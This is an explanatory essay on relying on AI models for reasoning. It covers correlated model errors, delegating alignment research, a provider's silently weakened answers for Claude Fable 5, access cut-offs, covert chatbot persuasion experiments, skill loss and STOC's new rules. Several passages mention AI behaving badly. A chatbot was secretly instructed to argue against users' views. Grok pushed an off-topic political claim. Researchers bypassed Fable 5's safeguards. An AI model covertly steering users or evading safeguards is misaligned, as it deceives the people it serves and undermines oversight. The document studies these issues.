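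Different models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies and designs. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a user who doesn't know the answers can't tell which one.

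Some of this isn't specific to AI. People also fall for tempting wrong options, and if the answer key is wrong, good models will seem to share a mistake. Models also tend to get the same questions right or wrong because some questions are harder than others. This probably explains part of the correlations of roughly 0.38 to 0.65 that *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) found among five models on everyday calculations. Spiro found a higher average correlation, 0.77, between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but that figure should be discounted more because Spiro scored the forecasts against what happened. If an event with a 30% chance occurs, every forecaster who correctly said 30% is wrong by the same amount in the same direction. This affects human forecasters too, and Spiro cites correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 for them, so it can't easily explain the whole gap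 between them and the models. Spiro also tested older models, such as GPT-4o.

Correlations between pairs of models can hide how often a whole group fails together. If three models are each wrong 10% of the time and no two models' errors are correlated, all three could fail together on anywhere from 0% to 1% of questions. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, highlights the rate at which all models fail together because neither a vote nor a program that picks a model for each question can be right when every model is wrong. In Chen's test, all 67 models, from 21 providers, failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. That is 5.2%, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from their pairwise correlations. With so few problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. A program marked the answers by matching them to a key, so a few errors in the key would inflate the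 measured rate.

Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. According to *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), majority voting among equally good models has an error floor that no number of models can lower. In its simplified model, each AI has a hidden score on every question and errs when the score is too low. If each AI is right with probability α and the hidden scores have correlation ρ, the floor is

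Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the bell curve. For models that are right 90% of the time, a correlation of 0.5 gives a floor of 3.5%, so an unlimited number of them do worse than three independent ones. At 0.78, the average that Chen estimated for the 67 models on those mathematics problems, the majority would never be right more than about 92.7% of the time.

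Choosing a checker from another company is common advice, but Gorbett and colleagues found that it helped little. They tested 15 open-weight models from five families, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. It also varied from 0.5% to 29% between individual pairs, so a buyer would do better to look for an accurate checker first and measure particular pairs than to rely on the maker's name.

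Choosing diverse models can provide some independence. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models chosen for diversity with equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten tests, though the reduction ranged from about 0.2 to 4.3 per hundred questions. On the test with the largest reduction, they also left more questions unanswered.

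Kim and colleagues found that models with the same underlying architecture share more errors, which matters to a group that trains its own model partly to have a second opinion. A clinic that fine-tunes an open-weight model and checks its answers with another model from the same family should expect both models to miss many of the same mistakes. An independent check, one whose errors come from a different source, is easier to get from something other than a model, such as a calculation, a laboratory result or a person who has seen the original documents.

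### Delegating what one cannot judge

Track records and checks both require somebody who can recognise a good answer. John Wentworth, in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), argues that people usually can't delegate thinking well if they couldn't do it themselves. He is writing about alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, which many AI companies plan to automate. He opens with a comedy sketch in which a client asks for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some transparent. An expert explains that nobody can draw them, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

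A client like this asks for the wrong thing, can't tell an expert from a confident fool, and doesn't notice when the result is bad. Wentworth considers the failure to notice especially serious, because trial and error only corrects faults that someone sees. Training a model doesn't solve this problem. People who can't distinguish expert writing from plausible writing will reward the plausible kind, whether they work at an AI company or at a firm writing its own rubric. Wentworth recommends that clients learn more about the subject, and he expects even partial knowledge to help.

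A reviewer of Wentworth's essay replies that checking an idea is easier than coming up with it. If that were false, the reviewer argues, someone who had solved alignment could never convince anyone else, and open debate would be useless. Many everyday cases support this. For example, few people could develop a vaccine, but a conventional trial can show whether one works. Still, delegation often succeeds even when the client cannot check the work, because the work is standardised and other professionals notice when someone does it badly. A patient benefits from that scrutiny without being able to judge the doctor. Nonstandard work that a model does for one client gets no such scrutiny unless the client arranges it.

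Josh Clymer, in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, sums up the worry about grading as "garbage-in, garbage-out" and notes that the advantage of grading over generating might be small. In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano debated how suddenly AI would advance. Both set out their reasoning at length, but people who followed the debate couldn't agree on who was right. An AI could likewise make reasonable points without helping its readers decide.

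The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of work. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Joe Carlsmith is most optimistic about delegating research that people can evaluate by experiment or formal proof. He is less optimistic about conceptual research, but hopes the more easily evaluated work will help with it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, he is somewhat reassured that other fields have the same trouble evaluating AI work, since many people will then have a financial incentive to solve the problem. But he adds that mistakes in those fields may matter less, and that a solution could come too late.

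Everyday tasks also vary in how well they split into parts a client can check. A mathematical proof written for a proof checker splits almost perfectly, and the client only has to confirm that the theorem is the one she wanted. A summary of a lease splits less well, because a tenant can look up each clause in the summary but has to read the lease to find any that were left out. A ten-year housing strategy hardly splits at all, since every step can sound sensible while the plan fails, and the outcome comes too late to correct it. Somebody also has to judge whether the parts cover the whole task, and a client who couldn't have written the tests for a program herself is unlikely to notice that one is missing.

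The housing association with too many repair requests could reasonably defer to a model on how fast damp spreads or what a lift repair will cost, once it has compared the model's earlier estimates with the surveyors' findings and the bills. Hardwig's argument covers only claims for which there is evidence, so it gives the association no reason to defer about what it ought to want, such as whether to repair the damp bedroom before the lift.

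## What can a provider change without its users knowing?

When a clinic tests a rented model on several hundred old cases, the results describe the model as it was at the time. The provider runs the model on its own servers and can later replace the weights, rewrite the system prompt (the hidden instructions that accompany every question), or send some questions to a different model. The screen would look the same, so people who rent a model may not learn that it has changed since they tested it. How much this should worry them depends partly on what providers have actually done, and there is little documented evidence compared with the range of concerns people have raised.

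### Weaker answers without notice

The clearest case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Anthropic said in its launch post that automatic filters would stop the model from answering requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competitor. A flagged request would go to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and the user would get a notice.

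*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) points out that Anthropic's launch post left out a fourth filter, which Anthropic described on page 13 of a 319-page system card. The filter targeted requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as help with pretraining software or chip design. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less well, and Anthropic would neither notify users nor switch them to another model. Anthropic named three general ways of doing this: altering the prompt, adding a "steering vector" that pushes the model's internal activity in a chosen direction as it runs, and attaching a small set of extra trained weights. It gave no figure for how much worse the answers would be.

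Anthropic estimated that the filter would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Almost all customers would have been unaffected, but the effect on the rest could have been large. If the affected organisations sent only as much traffic as the average customer, about 30% of their requests would have received weakened answers. Companies that build language models probably send far more than average, so the true share was likely lower.

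The criticism was immediate. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* quotes Nathan Lambert, who wrote a textbook on how such models learn, saying that a model that "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me is categorically misaligned". *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a thread in which Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's. Some safety researchers hesitated to use Fable 5 at all because they couldn't tell whether their work would count as frontier development.

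Anthropic said it restricted this work because it feared speeding up developers whose safeguards might be weaker than its own. Whatever its motive, the restriction also protected Anthropic's lead. Anthropic later explained why it hadn't told users, in a statement reproduced in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*. It said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false alarms, according to the statement.

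This argument has some merit, because people often get around a filter by rewording a request until the warning stops, and a slightly worse answer gives them much less information than a warning does. But *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* also asks why, if silence works better, Anthropic didn't use it against cyberattacks, where a breach would presumably matter more.

A silent filter also hides its mistakes from users. On Wednesday 10 June, a writer at Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and saw the question passed to Opus 4.8. By the time the article appeared, Fable 5 was answering it normally. If the filter had been silent, the writer would have received a poorer answer without knowing there was a mistake to report, and Anthropic would have had one fewer report of a false alarm.

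Anthropic reversed the policy late that Wednesday. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman (*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, 2026), and warned that users might now see more false alarms. Anthropic now sends flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. The reversal addressed Lambert's complaint but not Howard's, since Anthropic still withholds its best model from this work.

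Critics learned of the safeguard from Anthropic's own document within hours of the release. They might never have noticed it from the answers alone. One researcher, commenting on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* after the reversal, said that a request about doubtful mathematics in a machine-learning paper had been sent to Opus 4.8. The work was good enough that the researcher would not have known about the switch without the notice. The episode shows that a provider can weaken answers selectively and that one was willing to, but not how often providers do so without disclosing it.

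Other complaints are harder to judge. In spring 2026, developers accused Anthropic of quietly degrading its programming tool, Claude Code. Gergely suggests in *Did capacity shortages turn Anthropic hostile to devs?* that Anthropic weakened the tool to save computing power, because it had planned for tenfold growth and got closer to eightyfold. If that is right, nobody meant to mislead anyone, but the effect on a firm relying on the tool would have been the same.

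### Losing access

Providers can also withdraw a model. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of the supply of its Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models to Windsurf, a start-up whose programming tool was built around other companies' models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025), Windsurf had less than a week's notice and said it had been willing to pay for the capacity. Days earlier, news had leaked that OpenAI planned to buy the company. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", and also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity.

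Van Klinken (2025) notes in *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* that the purchase was still unconfirmed. Windsurf therefore lost its supply over a deal that might not happen. It offered customers a rival model from Google at a discount and let those with their own Anthropic accounts connect them. Windsurf also competed with Claude Code. Few companies that buy AI models are likely to be acquired by their provider's main competitor, but many could see their provider start selling a product like theirs.

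A year later the US government forced a much wider withdrawal. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that an export-control order arrived on 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release. The order barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

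The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic maintains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

The damage was probably small, because Anthropic's other models stayed available and customers had had only three days to come to depend on Fable 5. The same order against a model that hospitals had used for a year would be far more serious. Fable 5 also came back with a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts harmless programming work more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that users complained in July that the model had got worse. They were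 at least partly right, and Anthropic had told them why.

### Why a hidden change is a different harm

A customer knows immediately when a provider cuts off access, because work stops. The customer can then switch to another model, do the job by hand or wait. The loss may be large, but the customer can prepare by testing a second model and keeping it ready.

Customers who don't know that a provider has changed a model will keep relying on it as before. Suppose a clinic tests a model and finds that it gives wrong advice in 2% of cases, and the provider then makes a change that raises the rate to 6%. Staff would still trust the model as if the rate were 2%. Even if somebody eventually noticed, the clinic might not know when the change happened or which patients' cases to review.

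Regular testing can miss such changes. If the clinic reruns 100 random cases every month and investigates when the model gets six or more wrong, it would raise a false alarm in about 1.5% of months at the old error rate, but would catch the change in only about 56% of months at the new one. Using more cases would help, but a change that affects only certain subjects, as the Fable 5 filter did, would still go unnoticed if none of the cases covered those subjects. There are also technical ways to confirm which model is being served, but a provider can alter the prompt without changing the model.

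A group that runs its own copy of a model avoids hidden changes by a provider, because the weights stay the same until the group changes them. This is true even if the group uses the model without further training, so the risk of hidden changes is a reason to hold the weights and only indirectly a reason to train them.

### Do providers train on customers' data?

There is much less reason to fear that providers secretly train on what business customers send them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all promise in their standard business terms not to train on this data by default, and no public evidence shows that any of them has broken that promise.

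Customers can't examine a provider's training data, so a breach of a contract that bars training on their data could go unnoticed for a long time. The lack of evidence of breaches is therefore less reassuring than it would be if they were easy to see. But many employees would have to keep quiet, and the provider would be risking lawsuits and its most valuable customers for data it could often buy. On present evidence, a firm with such a contract has little reason to think its provider is ignoring it.

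A customer has more reason to watch for changes in the terms. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, partly on prompts customers sent through its developer service, and didn't make "no training" the default there until March 2023. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all customers' traffic for 30 days, even when they reach the model through another company's cloud. It promises to log every time a person looks at this material, to delete it afterwards in almost all cases, and not to train on it. Anthropic says it needs the records to detect attacks spread over many requests. That is plausible, but a law firm that sends confidential files to the model now has to trust Anthropic with them for a month.

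The promise may also not cover the test tasks and marking standards that matter most to the firms Nadella has in mind. AI companies increasingly send engineers to work inside their customers' businesses, where they help write this material. AI companies pay for such material when they train models, and who owns it depends on the individual contract. A provider can also compete with a customer without using its data, and Anthropic hurt Windsurf by controlling its supply of models.

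### Can a chatbot quietly change people's minds?

A provider could also use its model to push opinions. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatment. People noticed at once. It would be more worrying if a chatbot pushed opinions subtly, over months, on people who trust it.

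AI models are persuasive when they argue openly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found in experiments with 6,923 people that AI changed minds more reliably than world-championship debaters and professional canvassers, apparently because it can produce more information faster. Models can be persuasive even when they are wrong. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Models told to argue for the theory substantially raised belief in it, and people trusted AI more after those conversations than after ones in which it argued against the theory. Later corrections undid the effect. Telling the model to give only accurate information also greatly reduced it, but in a commercial chatbot the provider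 writes that kind of instruction.

In all these studies, people sat down to discuss the topic in question. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that raised the topic during ordinary use. They built a chatbot much like the commercial ones, recruited registered voters from three American states, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group kept the ordinary chatbot. The second got a version secretly instructed to argue against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The third used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had a single conversation in which it openly argued against their view.

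The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it comes up easily in talk about jobs and money. Even so, the secret instructions moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by only about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the one open conversation. The margin of error on the smaller figure runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so by itself it is compatible with no effect. A more sensitive three-question scale showed a small shift of 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

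Much of the explanation is that the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. 40% of the people assigned to it never encountered the subject, even though the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week and, when openings were scarce, added economic news and suggested topics. Rarity doesn't explain everything, because the estimated effect was still only 0.068 after the researchers adjusted for people who never saw the argument. When the chatbot did bring up basic income, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

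The comparison also somewhat overstates the advantage of the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while some of the covert arguments were weeks old when their effect was measured. In a side experiment, participants discussed social media with a chatbot told to favour it, and about 60% of the effect remained three weeks later. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded at the same rate, it would still be about six times as large as that of eight weeks of covert argument.

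The chatbot was also detectable, despite its subtlety. People in the covert group used it as much as the others and trusted it about as much, but they were slightly more likely to call it biased and less willing to keep using it. Users would presumably notice sooner if a provider pushed harder. This fits the conclusion of *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) that there is so far no sign outside the laboratory of AI persuasion on the scale the studies would suggest.

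A determined company could do more than this experiment tried. Velez and colleagues only changed the chatbot's instructions, whereas a provider could train a model to persuade. Their participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material. However, the researchers expect weaker effects on issues where people have already taken sides. A shift of 1 point, if real, could decide a close election.

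The result is least reassuring for people who outsource their reasoning, because it concerns opinions that users mostly hadn't asked about. A chatbot can promote basic income only when the conversation allows it, but a housing association that asks a model which contractor to hire is asking for a recommendation, and may act on it without further discussion. A slight preference for one firm could then affect every such decision. The association's best protection is to compare the model's choices with the bids and, later, with the repairs.

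## What happens to human judgment when AI does the reasoning?

A housing association that checks a model's choice of contractor against the bids and the finished repairs needs somebody who can recognise a bad repair. People acquire that kind of judgment largely by making attempts and finding out when they are wrong. If a model makes the attempts instead, an experienced surveyor could lose the skill, and a trainee who has always had the model might never acquire it. Either could also follow the model's explanation and wrongly believe that they understand the problem. Researchers have much better evidence on whether people acquire skills with AI than on whether experts lose them.

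### Learning from one's own attempts

AI researcher Jason Wei's essay *Life lessons from reinforcement learning* applies a lesson from training reasoning models to a human career. A model can be trained to imitate people's worked solutions, or it can learn "on-policy", through reinforcement learning on its own attempts. Imitation is useful until some of the model's attempts succeed. After that, Wei argues, the model should learn from its own attempts, because its strengths differ from those of the people it would be copying.

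Wei compares school to the imitation stage. After graduating, Wei kept imitating successful people, but eventually concluded that this could never lead to surpassing them because they were using strengths that Wei lacked. One colleague's bold experiments succeeded more often because the colleague had written the underlying code. Wei liked reading data closely and testing one component of a system at a time, and did better by working that way. Wei also once spent a month checking which earlier guesses had been right.

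The essay isn't about relying on AI, but the comparison applies there too. Someone who reads a model's answer before trying the question is imitating, while someone who tries first and then compares answers gets feedback on her own attempt. The comparison also explains why beginners need to be shown how to do things, because a person who can't yet get anything right has no successes to build on, like a model whose attempts all fail.

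People differ from models in ways that matter here, though. DeepSeek's R1-Zero needed millions of graded attempts, far more than anyone makes at a profession. People manage with fewer partly because a good teacher tells them what went wrong instead of only giving a mark. A clear explanation therefore helps a person more than the analogy suggests, and an AI that explains well could speed up learning. A surveyor who stops estimating repairs also gets rusty, whereas a model's weights stay the same when training stops, so the analogy doesn't cover losing a skill.

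It also raises a problem for the claim that building verifiers preserves a group's judgment. Staff who mark a model's attempts act as the verifier, and the model receives the corrections. A surveyor who scores a thousand of the model's repair estimates will improve her own estimates only if she later learns which of her scores were wrong. Writing a rubric may still improve her judgment, but that isn't practice in Wei's sense. The main experiments on AI and learning have studied people who use models, not people who train them, so they test the claim only indirectly.

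### Learning something new with AI

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT or any other AI, and the rest could use only traditional resources. Everyone then took a short test without help. About a week later, they took another test and wrote another essay, again without help.

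The students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points above the other group's 56.3% on the first test and 3.9 points above its 50.0% on the second. Graders also rated their unaided essays 0.24 standard deviations higher. The students with AI had spent slightly less of their time writing and more reading and searching, and most had used ChatGPT mainly to explain things.

Students who had ChatGPT write for them benefited less from it. Their first essays earned higher ratings, but that advantage was gone when they wrote alone a week later. This is weak evidence, because students chose how to use the AI, and only 9% of those who used it had it write for them, or roughly seven people if about half of the students were in the AI group.

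Contractor and Reyes describe other experiments with mixed results. Shen and Tamkin found that software developers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar library of ready-made code did substantially worse on a later test without AI. Autor and colleagues found that an AI drafting tool improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. A senior lawyer can presumably tell where a draft is better than her own would have been, while a junior may only be able to copy it. But Contractor and Reyes also cite Cruces and colleagues, who found that adults with less education kept some of their gains, so experience can't be the whole explanation.

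Motivation may matter as much. The undergraduates knew a test was coming and that their payment depended on it. An employee who uses AI to finish a report by Friday usually faces no test on its contents, and has less reason to ask the AI for an explanation instead of having it write the report.

### Why tutoring trials disagree

Schools and universities have run larger and longer trials. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 800 papers relevant to schools and found only 20 with strong evidence of cause and effect. In those 20, students did better while they had the AI, but results were mixed once they worked without it. A November update (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, 2026) counted 52 such papers. Several of the biggest trials came out in 2026, with conflicting results.

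The most encouraging school trial, reported in Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), took place in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone with 1,763 students. Researchers randomly assigned half of the classrooms to use Gemini in half of their lessons for eight weeks. In those lessons, the teacher introduced the topic, pairs of students worked through it with Gemini, and the teacher then led a discussion. Gemini asked guiding questions in 76% of its messages and gave a direct solution in only 2%. The Gemini classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, enough to lift an average student from the 50th percentile to the 60th.

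Google has a stake in this result, but it registered its plan in advance and paid an outside firm to write and run the tests. The bigger problem is that the estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be trivial or very large. Students who were already good at mathematics gained more, so the tool may widen the gap between them and the rest.

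A trial at the University of Maryland found the opposite. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. Within the same course, sections with an AI tutor had final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than sections without one, roughly the difference between the 50th percentile and the 36th. Across all courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 standard deviations, which could more easily be due to chance. The estimated losses were larger for students who were the first in their family to attend university. Students with the tutor also participated less in the course's online learning system, by 0.90 standard deviations. However, final grades are an imperfect measure of learning, because students who skip graded online activities lose marks even if they know just as much.

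*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that a researcher on the university trial also worked on one that hinted at benefits from a little AI-powered mathematics practice for struggling middle-school pupils, so the differing results don't reflect a split between enthusiasts and sceptics.

In the largest trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) followed 7,200 students over three semesters. They asked instructors to design whatever AI tools would best suit their own classes, and randomly chose which classes would start using them at once and which a term later. The tools included tutors for exam practice, simulated clients to interview, and coaches that replied to questions with more questions. On exams without AI, usually supervised and on paper, scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations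 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59).

Li and colleagues credit the instructors' knowledge of their own students, which is close to Hayek's argument. But the instructors who describe adjusting their tools mention rewriting prompts, not training models. One changed the prompt several times because the chatbot "kept giving out details and answering discussion questions". Most of the instructors made students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before seeing an answer, an approach that follows from Wei's analogy. The trial was too small to compare different kinds of tools, so it can't show whether this approach caused the improvement.

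Study time may explain much of the disagreement. In Sierra Leone, students used Gemini during supervised lessons. Contractor and Reyes gave both groups the same 35 minutes, and Li and colleagues detected no change in course participation. Learning improved in all three cases. At Maryland, participation fell sharply, and so did grades. Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* (2026) reports that pupils in 18 Tennessee middle schools seldom used an AI tutor that coached them instead of giving answers. Their small gains were similar to those from the same practice software without the tutor. AI may therefore help people who put in the same effort as before and harm those who use it to do less. However, this explanation was formed after the results were known, and the trials differ in many other ways. A better test would give two groups the same tutor and fix the study time of only one.

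### Losing a skill one already has

To show that experts lose a skill, researchers would need to measure their unaided work before they started using AI and again months later, ideally alongside similar experts who never used it. Few have done so. Observational evidence from Polish clinics suggests that doctors found fewer bowel growths in examinations without AI after they had started using it to look for them than before. But the later patients may simply have had fewer growths. The senior patent lawyers, by contrast, got better at unaided work after using AI, although they may not have used it long enough to get out of practice.

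Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *AI Epistemic Risks*, warn that AI could cause cognitive decline because it lets people hand over mental work in a way that earlier technologies didn't. People very likely lose skills they never use, and the main uncertainty is how quickly this happens and how much occasional practice would prevent it. A clinic can find out for itself by having its doctors do some examinations without AI and tracking what they find, which also gives the doctors practice.

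### Accepting wrong answers

People who can't solve a problem themselves often rely on the model's explanation to decide whether its answer is right. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how well this works. They paid high-school graduates to judge a model's answers to difficult science and mathematics questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with a bonus for each correct judgment. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong. The participants were split into five groups of 25, and each group saw something different alongside the answers.

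People who saw only the model's answer judged it correctly 53.8% of the time, barely better than chance. This rose to 60.4% both for people who saw the model's full working and for people who saw arguments for and against the answer. The full working led people to accept more right answers (76%, compared with 61%) but did not help them spot wrong ones. The paper's figures imply that they accepted about 55% of wrong answers, compared with 53% for people who saw only the answer. People who saw arguments on both sides accepted 68% of right answers and about 47% of wrong ones.

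Palod and colleagues conclude that a model's reasoning persuades people regardless of whether the answer is correct. Their figures only partly support this, because a two-point difference in accepting wrong answers could easily be chance with so few people. But every group accepted roughly half of the wrong answers. Seeing the model's reasoning helped most when people had some familiarity with the problem, and seeing arguments for and against the answer helped most when they had none. A firm whose staff check work outside their expertise could therefore ask the model to argue both for and against its answer.

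A mistaken feeling of understanding is harder to measure than a wrong judgment, because researchers have to compare what people think they learned with what they actually learned. Contractor and Reyes made a similar comparison by asking students how much AI had changed, or would have changed, their test scores. Students who had been allowed to use AI guessed close to the truth on average, while those who had been forbidden to use it overestimated the benefit. In that experiment, using AI didn't lead students to overestimate how much it had helped them. But those students had just taken two tests without AI, which most users never do.

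### If the AI is more accurate than the person

Whether any of this matters depends partly on how good the model is. Suppose that it is right 95% of the time on a task where a particular employee is right 80% of the time. If she accepts every answer, she will also be right 95% of the time. If she instead reviews its answers, catches a share c of the wrong ones, finds the right answer for a share r of those she catches, and mistakenly overrules a share f of the right ones, her accuracy becomes

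0.95 + 0.05cr − 0.95f.

She improves on the model only if f is less than cr/19. If she catches half of its errors and corrects 80% of those, she must overrule fewer than about 2% of its right answers. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, the people who saw the model's working rejected 24% of the right answers. They would probably have rejected fewer if the model had usually been right, but the 2% limit shows how good a reviewer has to be before her corrections help.

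An employee who never learns to do the task herself may therefore lose very little on ordinary cases, which fits the philosophers' view that deferring to a reliable source is often rational. The skill matters more for cases unlike those in the model's record, or when the model is unavailable, as Fable 5 was in June 2026. It also matters more to a profession than to any one member. A single trainee surveyor loses little by relying on the model, but if all trainees do, in twenty years nobody will be able to tell whether the model's estimates have gone wrong or write the tests for its successor.

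A false sense of understanding can do harm even when the model is right. Suppose a model correctly says that a damp wall needs ventilation. The manager thinks she now understands damp, so she orders ventilation for the next damp wall, which has a leaking pipe behind it. The model might have diagnosed that wall correctly too, but she saw no need to ask. However good the model becomes, the association's staff will also still need practice in deciding what they want from it, such as whether to deal with damp before the lift.

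Optimists reply that people have had the same fear about earlier tools. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of a king who warned that writing would weaken people's memories and make them seem wise without being so. People with libraries and calculators probably remember less and do less mental arithmetic, but few would give up either. *Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs* grants that calculators freed time for more complex work. It argues that society as a whole understands arithmetic as well as ever, because the rules that calculators follow are exact and anyone can look them up. A language model follows no such published rules, and people use it for the critical thinking that they still did themselves when they had calculators.

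The same paper's objection that models are unreliable has weakened as models have improved, but its point about transparency has held up better. The comparison with calculators works best where an exact check exists, because a proof checker can verify a model's proof without anyone understanding how the model found it. The comparison works worst where the user also lets the model decide what the problem is, since someone with a calculator still has to know which numbers to multiply.

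### Making authors explain their work

Theoretical computer scientists face an extreme version of the problem, because models now prove results in their field that almost nobody understands. In October, the day after OpenAI released 372 results, Aaronson (2026) wrote about them in *The Mathocalypse*. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many problems are hard for computers to solve even approximately. A proof checker had confirmed it, but almost no human had understood any of the proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, Aaronson's wife, had worked towards proving the conjecture for as long as Aaronson had known her. She found the paper so badly written that it was "impossible to read it without AI help".

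The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 in response to AI. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says the main reason is that people can now generate papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the area or why anyone studies it. Researchers go to the conference partly to learn from one another, and such authors couldn't answer basic questions about their own papers.

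The programme committee's 99 members also worried about volume. STOC received about 800 papers in each of the two previous years, and the committee thought 1,200 to 1,600 was a reasonable guess for 2027, so it limited each author to five papers. Even so, STOC's public list shows 1,665 papers.

STOC's *Call for Papers* allows authors to use AI as much as they like, but they must disclose any substantive use and take full responsibility for the contents. Every listed author must be human. Submissions are no longer anonymous and are public from the start, partly to discourage rushed drafts. Reviewers may use AI too, but the committee expects them to evaluate the work themselves.

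The most unusual rule requires a video for every paper, and the committee treats a paper without one as withdrawn. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* call for a 20-to-30-minute talk in which at least one author, visible on screen, explains the problem, why the results matter, the ideas behind the proofs and how the authors overcame the main difficulties. Authors may use AI to help prepare the slides or edit the recording, but a person has to give the talk. A plain recording at a whiteboard is enough. The video can't introduce new claims or supply a missing proof.

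*The STOC Video* (Huiberts, 2026) recounts that STOC began asking authors for videos in 2020, in response to Covid, so that people could watch talks without travelling. The 2027 videos are private and are meant as evidence that authors understand their work. Reviewers don't have to watch them, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. A correct proof of a famous conjecture could therefore be rejected because its authors can't explain it. This policy makes sense if the conference exists to spread understanding, but it could also exclude researchers who understand their work well and present it badly.

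A recording is a fairly weak test. An AI can write the script, an author can rehearse it, and nobody can interrupt to ask why a step works. Only one author has to appear, so the recording provides no evidence about the others. The committee calls the rules experiments. It will announce paper decisions in February 2027, and the talks in June will better show whether authors can answer questions.

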